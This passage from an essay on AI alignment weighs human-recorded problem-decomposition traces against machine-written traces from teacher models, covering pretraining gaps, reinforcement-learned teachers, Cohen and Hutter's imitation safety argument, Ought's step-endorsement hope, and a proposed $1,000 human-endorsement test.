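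Human traces also reflect a particular group's decisions about what matters, while machine traces reflect the teacher model's priorities, which are shaped by its developer's training, the author of the prompt and whoever wrote the answer key. If the traces of the transit comparison always give construction cost more weight than noise, that weighting may not have been anyone's deliberate choice.

### Is the human judgment already in the model?

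One reply is that recording a few thousand more human decisions adds little, because language models already reflect how people think and what they value. Developers trained them first on human writing and then on people's ratings.

The case for using prompted models and machine-written traces in place of human recordings is largely right. DecompRC needed few human examples, and a few expert examples were enough in Ought's prompts. GPT-4 could judge ways of splitting a program better than people could.

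The reply is weaker on the steps. People rarely write down how they divide a problem, so pretraining offers few examples. Before special training, models delegated in fewer than half of the recursive runs, and a hint to delegate more made them worse. Human feedback doesn't make up for this shortage if people rate only finished answers, because many sets of subquestions can lead to an answer they like. Ratings also blend the preferences of many people, most of whom know nothing about the city that has to choose a transit design.

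Much of how a modern teacher model works comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rather than from human text. Developers then train smaller models on the teacher's output, which *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes as cheaper and more effective for small models than reinforcement learning itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning could solve problems that its base model could not, and concludes that the training introduced new patterns of reasoning. If so, the base model had not already learned those patterns from pretraining on human text.

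Replacing human recordings with machine-written traces undermines the safety argument for imitation more than it undermines performance. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about imitators of people, and a model that imitates a teacher trained by reinforcement learning copies the kind of system they worry about. Ought's hope that a bad result could arise only through steps people endorse also fails if no person has looked at the steps. People can still inspect the steps afterwards, as Ought's staff did with ICE, but in a tree with thousands of calls, most will go unread.

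A project could test the reply directly by recording people on a small set of questions and keeping those traces out of training. At $1 per step, a thousand steps would cost about $1,000. Matching the recordings exactly would be a poor measure, because a machine that chose different subquestions might still be doing good work. A better test would show people both sets of steps and their results, and ask which they would endorse. Their choices would matter most on value judgments, because no answer key can settle those.
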